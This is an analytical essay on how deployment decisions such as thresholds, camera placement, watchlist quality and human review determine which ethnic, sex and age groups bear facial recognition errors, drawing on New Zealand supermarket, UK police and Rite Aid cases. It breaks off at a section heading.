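# How deployment choices decide which groups AI errors harm

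## What does a deployer decide, and how can that change who is harmed?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort people. Police forces compare faces in a crowd with photographs of suspects, welfare agencies score benefit claims for signs of fraud, and hospitals rank patients by how much care they seem to need. Each system uses a model, a program trained on past examples to turn data about a person into a score. Every model makes mistakes, and they often harm people of some ethnicities, sexes, ages or incomes more than others.

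An organisation can run the same AI model in a rich suburb or a poor one, on a strict setting or a lax one, and with staff who check its output or staff who simply follow it. The claim at issue is that these choices do more than the model's own flaws to determine which groups its errors harm. Explanations of this unequal harm usually start with those flaws, which can come from training the model on too few dark-skinned faces or on records that reflect old prejudice.

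### One alert in a supermarket

Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 supermarkets in New Zealand, tested facial recognition in 25 of them between February and September 2024. It wanted to identify people who had previously assaulted staff, stolen high-value goods or ignored a ban. The Australian company Vix Vizion is the *developer*, the organisation that builds or sells the system. Foodstuffs and its stores are the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system on people. The shop staff who see an alert and act on it are the *operators*.

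Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes a system that photographs everyone who enters a store, converts each face to a numerical signature and compares it with those on the store's watchlist. (A watchlist is a *reference database*, or set of stored photographs for comparison, used in live facial recognition.) Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the score is below 93%, the system deletes the image within a minute. At 93% or above, it alerts staff, and two of them must agree that the faces are "reasonably identical" before anyone responds. The store has a procedure for remedying misidentifications. Staff review the watchlist every quarter for poor images and repeated false alerts, and people on it can ask by email to be removed.

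The 93% mark is the *threshold*, the score at which the system raises an alert. Foodstuffs started the trial at 90%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to act if the score exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise not to act. The model only produces the score, so someone still has to choose τ.

This chain failed in a Rotorua store on 2 April 2024. Conchie's *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (2024) reports that two staff members told Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman shopping with her teenage son on her birthday, that she was banned and had to leave. She offered three forms of identification, but they kept questioning her for about ten minutes, and she left without her shopping. Foodstuffs later apologised and called it "a genuine case of human error", since the two-person check should have stopped it. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori digital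 expert interviewed in Te Ao Māori News' *Maori leaders question Bunnings facial recognition rollout* (2026), blames the software, which Taiuru says was trained mostly on American and European faces.

These accounts are compatible. If the software matched Solomon to someone else, the harm required both a false alert and staff who kept believing it despite her documents. We cannot tell from one incident whether a white shopper would have set off the same alert, or whether staff would have been more willing to listen to them.

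### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a system's performance at a given threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of people flagged among those who should be, and the *false positive rate* is the share flagged among those who should not be. In a face search, the false positive rate is the share of searches for someone absent from the database that still return a match. Raising the threshold tends to lower both rates, so fewer innocent shoppers trigger an alert, but the system misses more of the people on the watchlist.

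How much staff can trust an alert also depends on the *base rate*, the share of people passing through the system who should be flagged. Suppose 10,000 people enter a shop where the system catches 90% of those on the watchlist and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 10 of them are on the list, staff get 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If 500 are on the list, staff get 450 correct alerts and 95 false ones. With the same error rates, about 11 in 12 alerts are wrong in the first case and 1 in 6 in the second.

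A likeness score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the alert is right. The New Zealand trial required a score of at least 90%, later raised to 92.5%, for an alert. *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's summary of its inquiry, reports that the system raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 (69%) were confirmed matches. Some of the other 534 may have been correct but badly recorded.

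The trial also shows how much an error rate depends on the denominator. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, many of them of the same person, so even if all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, the rate would be only about 2.4 per million scans. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports the independent evaluator's count, which is that staff approached nine wrong people and asked two of them to leave. It also says that the company got it right "over 98% of the time". But only about half of the alerts led to an approach, so nine errors is roughly one for every 97 people approached. Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation, had made the same objection to earlier figures. It added four cases that Foodstuffs had not counted as mistaken identity, divided by the people approached instead of by all alerts, and turned an apparent 1 in 1,750 into 1 in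 175. None of these figures is the chance of a false alert per visit, which a shopper would presumably want to know.

That chance matters more to some people than to others because of *exposure*, which is how many people in a group come under the system and how often. Only people who shop in a store with cameras run the risk, and someone who buys groceries there every day runs it every day.

### From errors to harms

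A false alert that staff dismiss costs the shopper little or nothing. To get from errors to harms one has to follow each false alert to its end, which the following identity does:

> Wrongful harms to a group = people exposed × false positive rate × share of false alerts acted on × share not corrected in time

One can then weight the result by severity, so that an arrest counts for more than an awkward conversation. The identity is true by definition, as long as each share is a proportion of the cases that passed the previous step. Strictly, "people exposed" means people who should not be flagged, which is nearly everyone when the base rate is low.

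Suppose two groups have 100,000 people each, and a deployer puts its cameras where they scan 10,000 people from the first group and 40,000 from the second. The false positive rate is 1% for both groups, staff act on half of the false alerts, and nobody corrects the mistakes in time. The first group gets 100 false alerts and suffers 50 wrongful harms, while the second gets 400 false alerts and suffers 200 wrongful harms.

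A member of the second group is four times as likely to be harmed here, but a *model test*, which measures errors on a prepared dataset away from the place of use, would not reveal this. The *disparity ratio* (one group's error rate divided by the other's) is 1, and the *disparity gap* (one rate minus the other) is zero.

A difference in error rates alone can produce the same disparity. Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 people from each group, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the first group and 4% of the second. The harms are again 50 and 200. If the second group has both four times the exposure and four times the error rate, it suffers 800 harms to the first group's 50. The factors multiply, so the ratio of harms between two groups is the product of the ratios at each step. No step is inherently more important than the others, and each matters to the extent that it differs between groups.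 When several steps differ at once, this formula alone is not enough to divide the disparity among its causes.

A measure that reduces harm by the same proportion in every group therefore doesn't change the ratio between groups. If better checks cut the share of false alerts acted on from a half to a quarter, the number of people harmed in the first example falls from 50 and 200 to 25 and 100. That is 125 fewer people harmed, but the ratio is still four to one.

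The developer alone controls how well the scores separate one person from another. Most of what happens after that is up to the deployer, though not all of it:

| Factor | Who sets it | In the supermarkets |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Deployer | Which stores have cameras |
| False positive rate | Both | Vix Vizion's model; the stores' threshold and watchlist photographs |
| Share of false alerts acted on | Mainly the deployer; the developer through the design of alerts and screens | The two-person check and staff training |
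| Share not corrected in time | Mainly the deployer | How staff respond to a shopper's identification; watchlist reviews and removal requests |
| Severity | Mainly the deployer, within the law | Whether staff watch, question or remove the person |

The false positive rate in the table depends on the deployer as well as the developer. Sagen's critical reading of the regulator's full report, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, points out that the inquiry named four factors behind one serious misidentification, including the failure to check for low-quality watchlist images. Even good software will produce matches that its developer never measured if the deployer gives it a blurred photograph.

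Staff approached about half of all the people who triggered alerts, but the identity needs the share of *false* alerts that staff acted on. If nearly all of the 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, nine wrong approaches comes to under 2%, and the two-person check worked largely as Foodstuffs intended. The records do not allow much confidence in that figure. Sagen cites up to 13 cases in which the check failed and another 104 in which the store's notes left either the match or the approach unclear. If staff approached the wrong person in all 117, the share would exceed a fifth. Sagen adds that poor records also leave the ethnicity and gender of the misidentified people uncertain. Without reliable data on ethnicity, the identity cannot be calculated separately for Māori and white shoppers, which is the comparison that matters here.

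Severity differs from the other factors because it requires a value judgement. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares a program that screens job applications with one that informs decisions to detain defendants. When the screening program wrongly passes a candidate, the employer conducts an unnecessary interview. When a court tool wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous, the defendant may stay in jail. A job applicant is harmed by a wrongful rejection. In cases like that, and wherever a flag brings a benefit such as extra medical care, the harm falls on the people the system misses, so the identity has to start from the people who should be flagged and the share of them the system misses.

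### Where the idea comes from, and its rival

The term "deployment bias" comes from *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), which distinguishes seven ways machine learning can harm people. Six arise before anyone uses the system, from the state of the world the data record, people missing from the data, poor proxies for what developers want to measure, treating unlike groups as one, the training objective, and unrepresentative tests. The seventh, deployment bias, arises when people use a model for a problem other than the one its developers meant it to solve. For instance, courts have used scores built to predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences.

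In their notation, a model *f* makes a prediction *f*(*x*) about a person *x*, and a function *h* combines that prediction with other information *z* to reach a decision, *d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*). Developers usually test *f*, although it is *d* that affects people. An earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, concludes that good test results may not carry over when a model is used for a different task from the one it was tested on.

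Suresh and Guttag tie deployment bias to what Selbst and colleagues call the "framing trap", which is judging the fairness of the software alone when the whole system around it has to be fair. Their example is a tool that gives judges a risk score for each defendant and comes with a guarantee that, at the recommended thresholds, racial disparity stays below some limit. If judges follow the score only some of the time, they have in effect moved the threshold, and the guarantee weakens. If they depart from it more readily for some kinds of defendant, the guarantee may not hold at all. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 100 people in each of two groups, and judges *override* (decide against) the recommendation for 40 people in one group and 10 in the other. They then detain 60 people in the first group and 90 in the second, even though the tool recommended the same number for each.

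Both papers argue that use can produce unfairness that tests of a model cannot detect, but neither goes as far as the claim at issue, that use is the larger cause. Suresh and Guttag's framework places six of its seven sources of harm before deployment, which gives some support to the opposite view. Their definition of deployment bias also does not cover the worked example above, in which the deployer uses the model for its intended purpose but applies it to one group more than the other.

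There is evidence for the rival view that unequal harm comes mainly from biased models. When the supermarket trial began, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner to keep a close eye on Foodstuffs North Island* warned that even the most accurate face recognition software gives more false matches for people of colour, particularly women of colour. After the trial, the Commissioner still could not rule out such bias, because nobody had trained the software on New Zealand's population. Baumann's list of well-known cases begins with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. This disparity is present before any judge reads the score, which makes it strong evidence for the rival view.

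In another case on the same list, a widely used health care algorithm passed over Black patients because it predicted the cost of their care as a stand-in for their need of it. Cost was its *target*, the measurable outcome that developers train a model to predict. A model can predict its target well and still do harm if the target was a bad choice. It is harder to say in this case whether the fault lies with the model or with the people who chose its target, because the answer depends on who made that choice.

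A model's false positive rate depends on the threshold the deployer sets and the photographs the model is used on. When the deployer changes the threshold, the rates for two groups may change by different proportions, so a disparity of ten to one at one setting might be two to one at another. Testing the model on a police database makes it possible to check how the disparity changes.

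## How does the threshold decide which group bears the errors?

British police can compare an unknown suspect's face with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. The Home office, the interior ministry, bought the search software from Cognitec. An officer submits a photograph of the suspect (the *probe image*), often a still from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns stored photographs that score above a threshold.

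A false match directly affects someone in the reference database, not the person in the probe image. The wrongly matched person may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. They usually belong to the same ethnic group and sex as the person the police are looking for, so a high error rate in searches for Black women mostly harms other Black women.

### One algorithm at five settings

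The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the laboratory's searches for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The reference database held about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The true positive rate comes from 3,513 searches in which the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no photograph of the volunteer, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

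The software ranks faces extremely well. With no threshold at all, it put the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns somebody in every search for a person who is not there. The threshold has to separate the two situations, and it does so unevenly:

| Threshold | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | Disparity ratio | Disparity gap (percentage points) | True positive rate, everyone |
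|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 4.4 | 39.4 | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 9.9 | 21.3 | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | about 137 | 5.5 | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | undefined | 0.6 | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined | 0.0 | 91.9% |

In 1,000 searches for absent people from each group, the software would return a wrong person 510 times for the Black group and 116 times for the white group at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, it would do so 55 times for the Black group and less than once for the white group. Raising the threshold therefore increases the ratio between the groups' error rates about thirtyfold, but shrinks the gap between them to a seventh of its size. The stricter setting looks far more discriminatory if one considers only the ratio, and far less so if one considers only the gap.

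The gap between groups is a better guide than the ratio to how many people a change in threshold will spare. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes nine in ten of the false matches in searches for Black people, and it would be a mistake to reject that change because white people gain proportionally more. The ratio describes how the remaining errors are divided between groups. When the laboratory gave the six groups equal weight among the probe images, Black women made up 20% of the top-ranked wrong candidates with no threshold and 37% at a threshold of 0.7. The share of white men fell from 13% to 4%.

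The ratio of 137 is imprecise because the white rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false match. If each volunteer contributed about the same number of searches, the 168 white volunteers account for some 1,600, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one. The laboratory gives the rate a standard error, a measure of how far chance may have moved it, of 0.04 percentage points. A second false match would have cut the ratio to about 70, and with none the ratio could not have been calculated. The Black rate is still clearly higher, since a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such tests. The ratio of 9.9 at 0.75 is more reliable because the white rate there reflects about 40 false matches.

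False positive rates differ widely within racial groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate is 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so Black women account for almost all of the disparity between Black and white people at that setting. The rate for Asian men is 5.3%. Rates also differ by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

### Why the ratio and the gap move in opposite directions

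When a system searches for someone who has no stored photograph, the photographs of other people still receive scores. The false positive rate is the share of these searches in which the highest score is above the threshold. If two groups had identical distributions of highest scores, they would have identical false positive rates at every threshold. When the distributions differ, the threshold determines how much of that difference turns into errors.

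Two bell curves reproduce the laboratory's pattern fairly well. Suppose the top scores average 0.70 in searches for Black people and 0.63 in searches for white people, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in both. At a threshold of 0.7, 50% of searches for Black people have a top score above the threshold, compared with 12% of searches for white people. At 0.75 the shares are 20% and 2.3%, and at 0.8 they are 4.8% and 0.23%. As the threshold rises, the ratio between the two shares grows from 4 to 9 to 21, while the gap between them shrinks from 38 percentage points to 18 to less than 5.

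The reason lies in how quickly the tails thin out. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the ratio of their heights at a score *t* is

> exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)(*t* − *m*)/σ²], where *m* is the midpoint between the two means.

When μ₁ is the larger mean, this grows without limit as *t* rises. The gap is limited because both rates must lie between zero and 100%. When the threshold is so low that every search returns someone, both rates are 100% and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero when the threshold is so high that no search returns anyone. In between, it peaks at *m*, which is about 0.67 in this example. All five settings in the table are above that point.

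The curves are only an illustration, but they suggest that the true ratio at 0.8 could be closer to 20 than to 137. The ratio also doesn't have to rise with the threshold. If one group's scores are more spread out than another's, the curves can cross, and then which group has the higher error rate depends on the threshold. This may have happened in the test, where false matches were more common for Asian women than for Asian men at 0.75 (20.9% against 15.8%) but less common at 0.8 (3.0% against 5.3%), although the second difference is small enough to be chance.

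A larger database also makes a false match more likely, because each extra photograph is another chance of finding a lookalike. If a face has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching any one photograph, and the comparisons are independent, a search of 180,000 photographs returns at least one false match about 16% of the time, and a search of 19 million almost always does. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so false positive rates are probably higher in police use than in the laboratory at the same threshold.

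### What a high threshold costs

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives in the test, but it rejected many correct matches, and more often for some groups than others. It missed 13.1% of the Black people who were in the database, 8.7% of the white people and about 2% of the Asian people. For Black men, the figure was about 17%. At 0.8, it missed white people more often than Black people (1.3% compared with 0.8%).

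Whether these misses harm the group that has more of them depends on the purpose of the search. When police fail to identify a suspect, the suspect may benefit, but the miss harms the victim of the crime and anyone the suspect hurts later. Police also use the system to identify people who are missing or dead, and then a miss harms that person and their family.

On these photographs, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Compared with 0.8, it lowers the true positive rate by 1.6 points and the false positive rate for Black people from 5.5% to 0.6%. The true positive rate is also almost the same for Black and white people (96.8% and 96.9%). The National Physical Laboratory found that the remaining differences in false positives were not statistically significant, which is enough for a system to count as equitable under one of its criteria. This is a weak standard in a test with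 60 Black women. Their false positive rate at 0.85 was still 1.2%, compared with zero for white women, and a test with ten times as many volunteers might well show that the difference is real.

The volunteers' photographs were also much better than most police images. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook many of the blurred pictures. A grainy still from a doorbell camera can lower the score of a correct match, so a threshold that loses 3% of the matches in the test may lose many more in an investigation. The laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images.

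### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

The Home Office first received draft findings from the laboratory in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision the following month. The journalists Wilding and Boffey base this account on internal documents they describe in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

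The forces had complained that the stricter setting gave them too few leads and that "a once effective tactic" now returned results of little use. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex, but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

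That complaint is weaker than it looks, because a possible match may be wrong. Out of every 100 searches, 42 that would have returned someone at the old setting returned nobody at the new one. How much the police lost depends on how many of those results were correct, since false matches only create wasted work. The laboratory's figures suggest that nearly all of the 42 would have been false, because on its photographs even a jump from 0.7 to 0.9 loses only about 8% of correct matches. Poor probe images, however, make it more likely that the lost results were mostly correct. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises press coverage of a police inspectorate's report, says that some officers submitted blurred photographs or pictures containing several faces.

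The forces could test which reading is right by rerunning old searches at both settings, using only searches where other evidence later confirmed who the person was. The number of confirmed identifications that disappear at the higher threshold would measure what police lose by raising it. Without that number, the fall from 56% to 14% shows that the setting greatly affected police work, but not that it made the work worse.

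Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights", and that false matches waste police time as well as harming the people they identify. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces say in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) that police adopted the technology without adequate safeguards, and that it is "more by luck than design" that no individual is known to have been harmed. The data protection regulator, the ICO, first heard about the bias in late November 2025, over a year after the reversal, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

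The Home Office replies that no one becomes a suspect because of a score alone. Its *Summary* (2025) of the test explains that a trained user and then an investigating officer must compare the faces and look for other evidence before acting. It also says the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. Russell Webster, a criminal justice blog, links retrospective face search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man two months later.

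Human checks can make a lax threshold less harmful, but they narrow the disparity only if officers catch a larger share of the false matches in the groups that have more of them. The Home Office offers no evidence that officers do this.

The public cannot judge the present threshold because the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists what it is. According to the *Summary*, the software finds the right person in "over 99%" of searches at the setting police use, provided that the person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the true positive rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and higher below that. This suggests that police use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, though no official has confirmed it. The false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% at 0.8 and 38.5% at 0.75. At each tested setting from 0.8 down, both Black and Asian people had clearly more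 false matches than white people, although the Home Office says that the algorithm favours some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

More recent figures do not suggest that police have returned to the strict setting. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectorate may have counted differently from the chiefs' council, so the rise from 56% may mean little. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

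Some British police thresholds are public. Government data in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* list a threshold of 0.64 for cameras that scanned passengers at Holyhead. The Metropolitan Police has used the same figure for its live cameras since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. This threshold is not necessarily laxer than one of 0.8 for a database search, because each algorithm has its own scale. A score of 0.64 from one algorithm may be stronger evidence of a match than 0.8 from another.

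### One threshold for everyone, or one for each group?

If a single threshold gives Black women a hundred times as many false matches as white women, the police could set a higher threshold when searching for Black women. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning disagree about whether that is a remedy or a new kind of discrimination.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the standard case for separate thresholds. The paper defines "equalized odds" as every group having the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A weaker condition, "equal opportunity", requires only the same true positive rate. It suits decisions such as loans, where the main injustice is turning down people who would have repaid. Neither condition requires a new model. The deployer plots each group's true positive rate against its false positive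 rate at every possible threshold, then picks a point for each group so that the required rates match. To equalise both rates, the deployer may have to choose at random between two thresholds for some people.

In the British test, white people have a false positive rate of 2.4% at a threshold of 0.75, and Black people reach the same rate somewhere between 0.8 and 0.85. Using those two thresholds would equalize the false positive rates and keep the true positive rates within about two points of each other. But if the threshold for white people had previously been 0.8, this equality would come partly from raising their false positive rate from 0.04% to 2.4%, which helps no Black person. Keeping the threshold for white people at 0.8 and setting it at 0.9 for Black people would instead remove nearly all false matches in both groups, but the true positive rate would be 98.7% for white people and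 86.9% for Black people.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend a single threshold, on condition that it applies to an accurate estimate of risk. Let *p* be the probability that a person should be flagged, *B* the benefit of flagging someone correctly and *C* the cost of flagging someone wrongly. Acting does more good than harm when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

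> *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

This rule sets the same threshold for every group. If a wrongful detention is nine times as bad as a justified one is good, the authorities should detain anyone whose risk is above 90%. A lower threshold for one group would mean detaining some of its members on weaker grounds.

They object to equal error rates mainly because such rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, even when the risk estimates are perfect. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 people, everyone's risk is either 20% or 60%, and the authorities flag anyone above 50%. In the first group, 50 people have the higher risk. The authorities flag all 50, including 20 of the group's 60 harmless people, so the false positive rate is 33%. In the second group, only 20 people have the higher risk. The authorities flag all 20, including 8 of the group's 72 harmless people, so the rate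 is 11%. People with the same risk are treated the same in both groups, yet the first group's false positive rate is three times the second's. To equalise the rates, the authorities would have to flag some people and spare others with the same risk.

This is a good argument against treating every difference in error rates as bias. It is less persuasive when the risk estimates come from skewed records. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests will overstate that group's risk, and using a single threshold won't correct the error. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this limitation. Their rule also assumes that a wrongful flag harms everyone equally, which is doubtful if some people find it harder to clear their names.

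Applied to face search, this argument counts against a single similarity threshold, because a similarity score is not a probability. Suppose that one search in ten is for a person in the database, and that the threshold is 0.8. In 1,000 searches for Black women, the software finds 99 of the 100 who are there and returns a wrong person for 89 of the other 900, so only about 53% of its results are right. In 1,000 searches for white women, it also finds 99 but returns a wrong person only about once, so 99% of its results are right. Police who used the same threshold for both groups would accept much weaker evidence against Black women. Holding everyone to the same standard of proof would therefore require a different similarity threshold for each group.

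Separate thresholds have practical problems. The police would have to decide the ethnicity, sex and perhaps age of an unknown person from a photograph that may be too poor to show them, and a mistake would lead them to use the wrong threshold. Many people fit none of the categories. The test included 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity but has no separate error rates for them. Dividing the rest by three ethnicities, two sexes and four age bands would produce 24 thresholds, most of them based on fewer than 20 people. Explicitly treating people differently by race may also be unlawful, even when the aim is to reduce a disparity.

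A developer can avoid some of this by recalibrating the scores so that 0.8 means the same probability of a correct match in every group, which lets the deployer use one threshold. This is mathematically the same as setting a different threshold for each group on the old scale, and the software still has to estimate which group a face belongs to or learn the features that produce false matches. The calibration also holds only for the mix of searches used to produce it, because the share of correct results depends on the base rate.

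## How does the place of use decide who is exposed to errors?

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020 to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, gave these figures in a December 2023 court complaint that the digital rights group EFF quotes.

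Non-white areas had 20% of the stores but 60% of the stores with face recognition. A store in a non-white area was therefore about six times as likely to have face recognition as a store in a white area. If the software had made errors at the same rate everywhere and the stores had been equally busy, 60% of the false alerts would still have come from non-white areas.

The FTC also alleged that false alerts were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in stores in white areas. If so, the difference in false alerts was even larger than the sixfold difference in exposure.

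Rite Aid also decided whose photographs went on the watchlist. According to the FTC, the company told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and staff added tens of thousands of people. Many of the images were poor stills from security cameras or pictures from employees' phones. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid regularly ignored its own standards for image quality.

A bad photograph on a shared watchlist can cause errors in any store whose cameras use the list. One image set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 Rite Aid stores from New York to Seattle. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another in May 2020, which produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, nearly 5% of the system's total, and 99% of them came from the Los Angeles area. If Rite Aid had compared each photograph only with shoppers in nearby stores, it would have prevented almost all of the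 alerts from the Bronx photograph without changing the software.

Staff who believed false alerts followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid did not track its false alerts, so it is impossible to say how much of the harm to Black and Asian shoppers came from where it put the cameras and how much from the software. To settle the case, the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology, though it said it disagreed with the allegations. In 2020 it had told Reuters that it chose stores based on their history of theft, crime data and whether the building was suitable. The police in London give a similar reason for where they put their cameras.

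### Where London's cameras go

London's Metropolitan Police scans passers-by with cameras on vans and, more recently, on lampposts. The London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place* (2025) reports an analysis by Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the assembly. Of 180 deployments in 2024, 92 were in areas where the Black share of the population was above London's average. These areas included Thornton Heath in Croydon, where 40% of residents are Black, and Northumberland Park in Haringey, where 36% are.

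This is weaker evidence of unequal exposure than it looks. If half of London's areas had above-average Black populations, choosing places at random would put about 90 of the 180 deployments in them, and the actual number was 92. The true proportion of such areas is probably less than half, since a few areas with very large Black populations pull the average up, but the analysis doesn't give it. Garbett's researchers also had only approximate locations, and they counted deployments rather than faces scanned. Many people who walk past a camera on a shopping street live somewhere else.

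The police say they put the cameras where there is more crime. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* credits the cameras with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. If crime is concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, so are its victims, and a rule that kept cameras out of areas with many Black residents would deny those residents whatever protection the cameras provide. This is a serious argument even if putting cameras where there is more crime exposes Black people to more errors.

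The force's written policy limits where officers may use live cameras. According to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they may use them only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Officers identify crime hotspots from crime data, intelligence and the force's operational experience, not from the number of people passing by. The court held that these rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. It did not decide whether they expose some ethnic groups more than others, because the claimants did not bring a challenge under public bodies' equality duty.

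A rule for placing cameras can expose ethnic groups unequally even if it never mentions ethnicity. Placing cameras where crime is highest might be justified if it leads to more arrests per face scanned, which can be measured. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* attributes the choice of Croydon for a six-month trial of fixed cameras to its high crime rates and to earlier deployments there. Over 470,000 people passed those cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is one arrest for every 2,700 people, compared with about one for every 3,100 across London in the year to September 2025. The difference is small, although most of the other deployments were presumably in high-crime places too.

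### Could eight out of ten be chance?

London's facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised 2,077 alerts. All but ten were correct, according to a briefing by POST, the British Parliament's science office. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The police force said this figure came from "a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Police did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

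Ten cases are too few to measure a disparity precisely, but they can be enough to detect a large one. If every face carried the same risk of a false alert, the number of Black people among the ten would depend only on their share of the faces scanned. The chance of getting eight or more is then a standard binomial calculation:

| Black share of faces scanned | Chance that 8 or more of 10 false alerts concern Black people | False alerts per Black face, relative to other faces |
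|---|---|---|
| 13.5%, as in London's population | about 4 in a million | 26 times |
| 40%, as in Thornton Heath | 1.2% | 6 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 times |

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. By that standard the imbalance is significant even if the whole year's crowd was as Black as the population of Thornton Heath. It stops being significant only if Black people made up nearly half of all those scanned. (With a stricter two-sided test, which also allows for surprises in the other direction, the limit is about 44%.)

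The force did not say which test it used, either in its announcement or in the passage that the BBC quotes. It may have compared the false alerts with all alerts instead of with all faces. If about half of the 2,077 alerts concerned Black people, finding that eight of the ten false alerts did too would just miss statistical significance. But that comparison tests whether an alert about a Black person is more likely to be false than one about a white person, not whether a Black passer-by is more likely to set off a false alert.

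The binomial calculation assumes that the ten alerts were independent. If one bad watchlist photograph produced several of them, as happened on a huge scale at Rite Aid, they are weaker evidence than ten independent alerts would be. Campaigners also drew attention to the figure after seeing it, and striking patterns are easier to find when people look for them afterwards. Neither problem makes a four-in-a-million chance unremarkable, but either could matter for a 1% chance.

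The ethnic make-up of the crowd is missing from the data. Hyphen (2024) reports that StopWatch, a group that campaigns on police stops, questioned the fairness of the cameras because there was no such breakdown. The police immediately delete the biometric data of people who don't match the watchlist, which protects privacy but also removes the denominator needed to calculate error rates for each ethnic group. Observers could estimate the crowd's make-up by counting passers-by at a sample of deployments. A larger sample of false alerts would also help, but the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* puts the number for "last year" at 12, and at that rate it would take about eight years to collect a hundred.

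### How the crowd and the watchlist multiply

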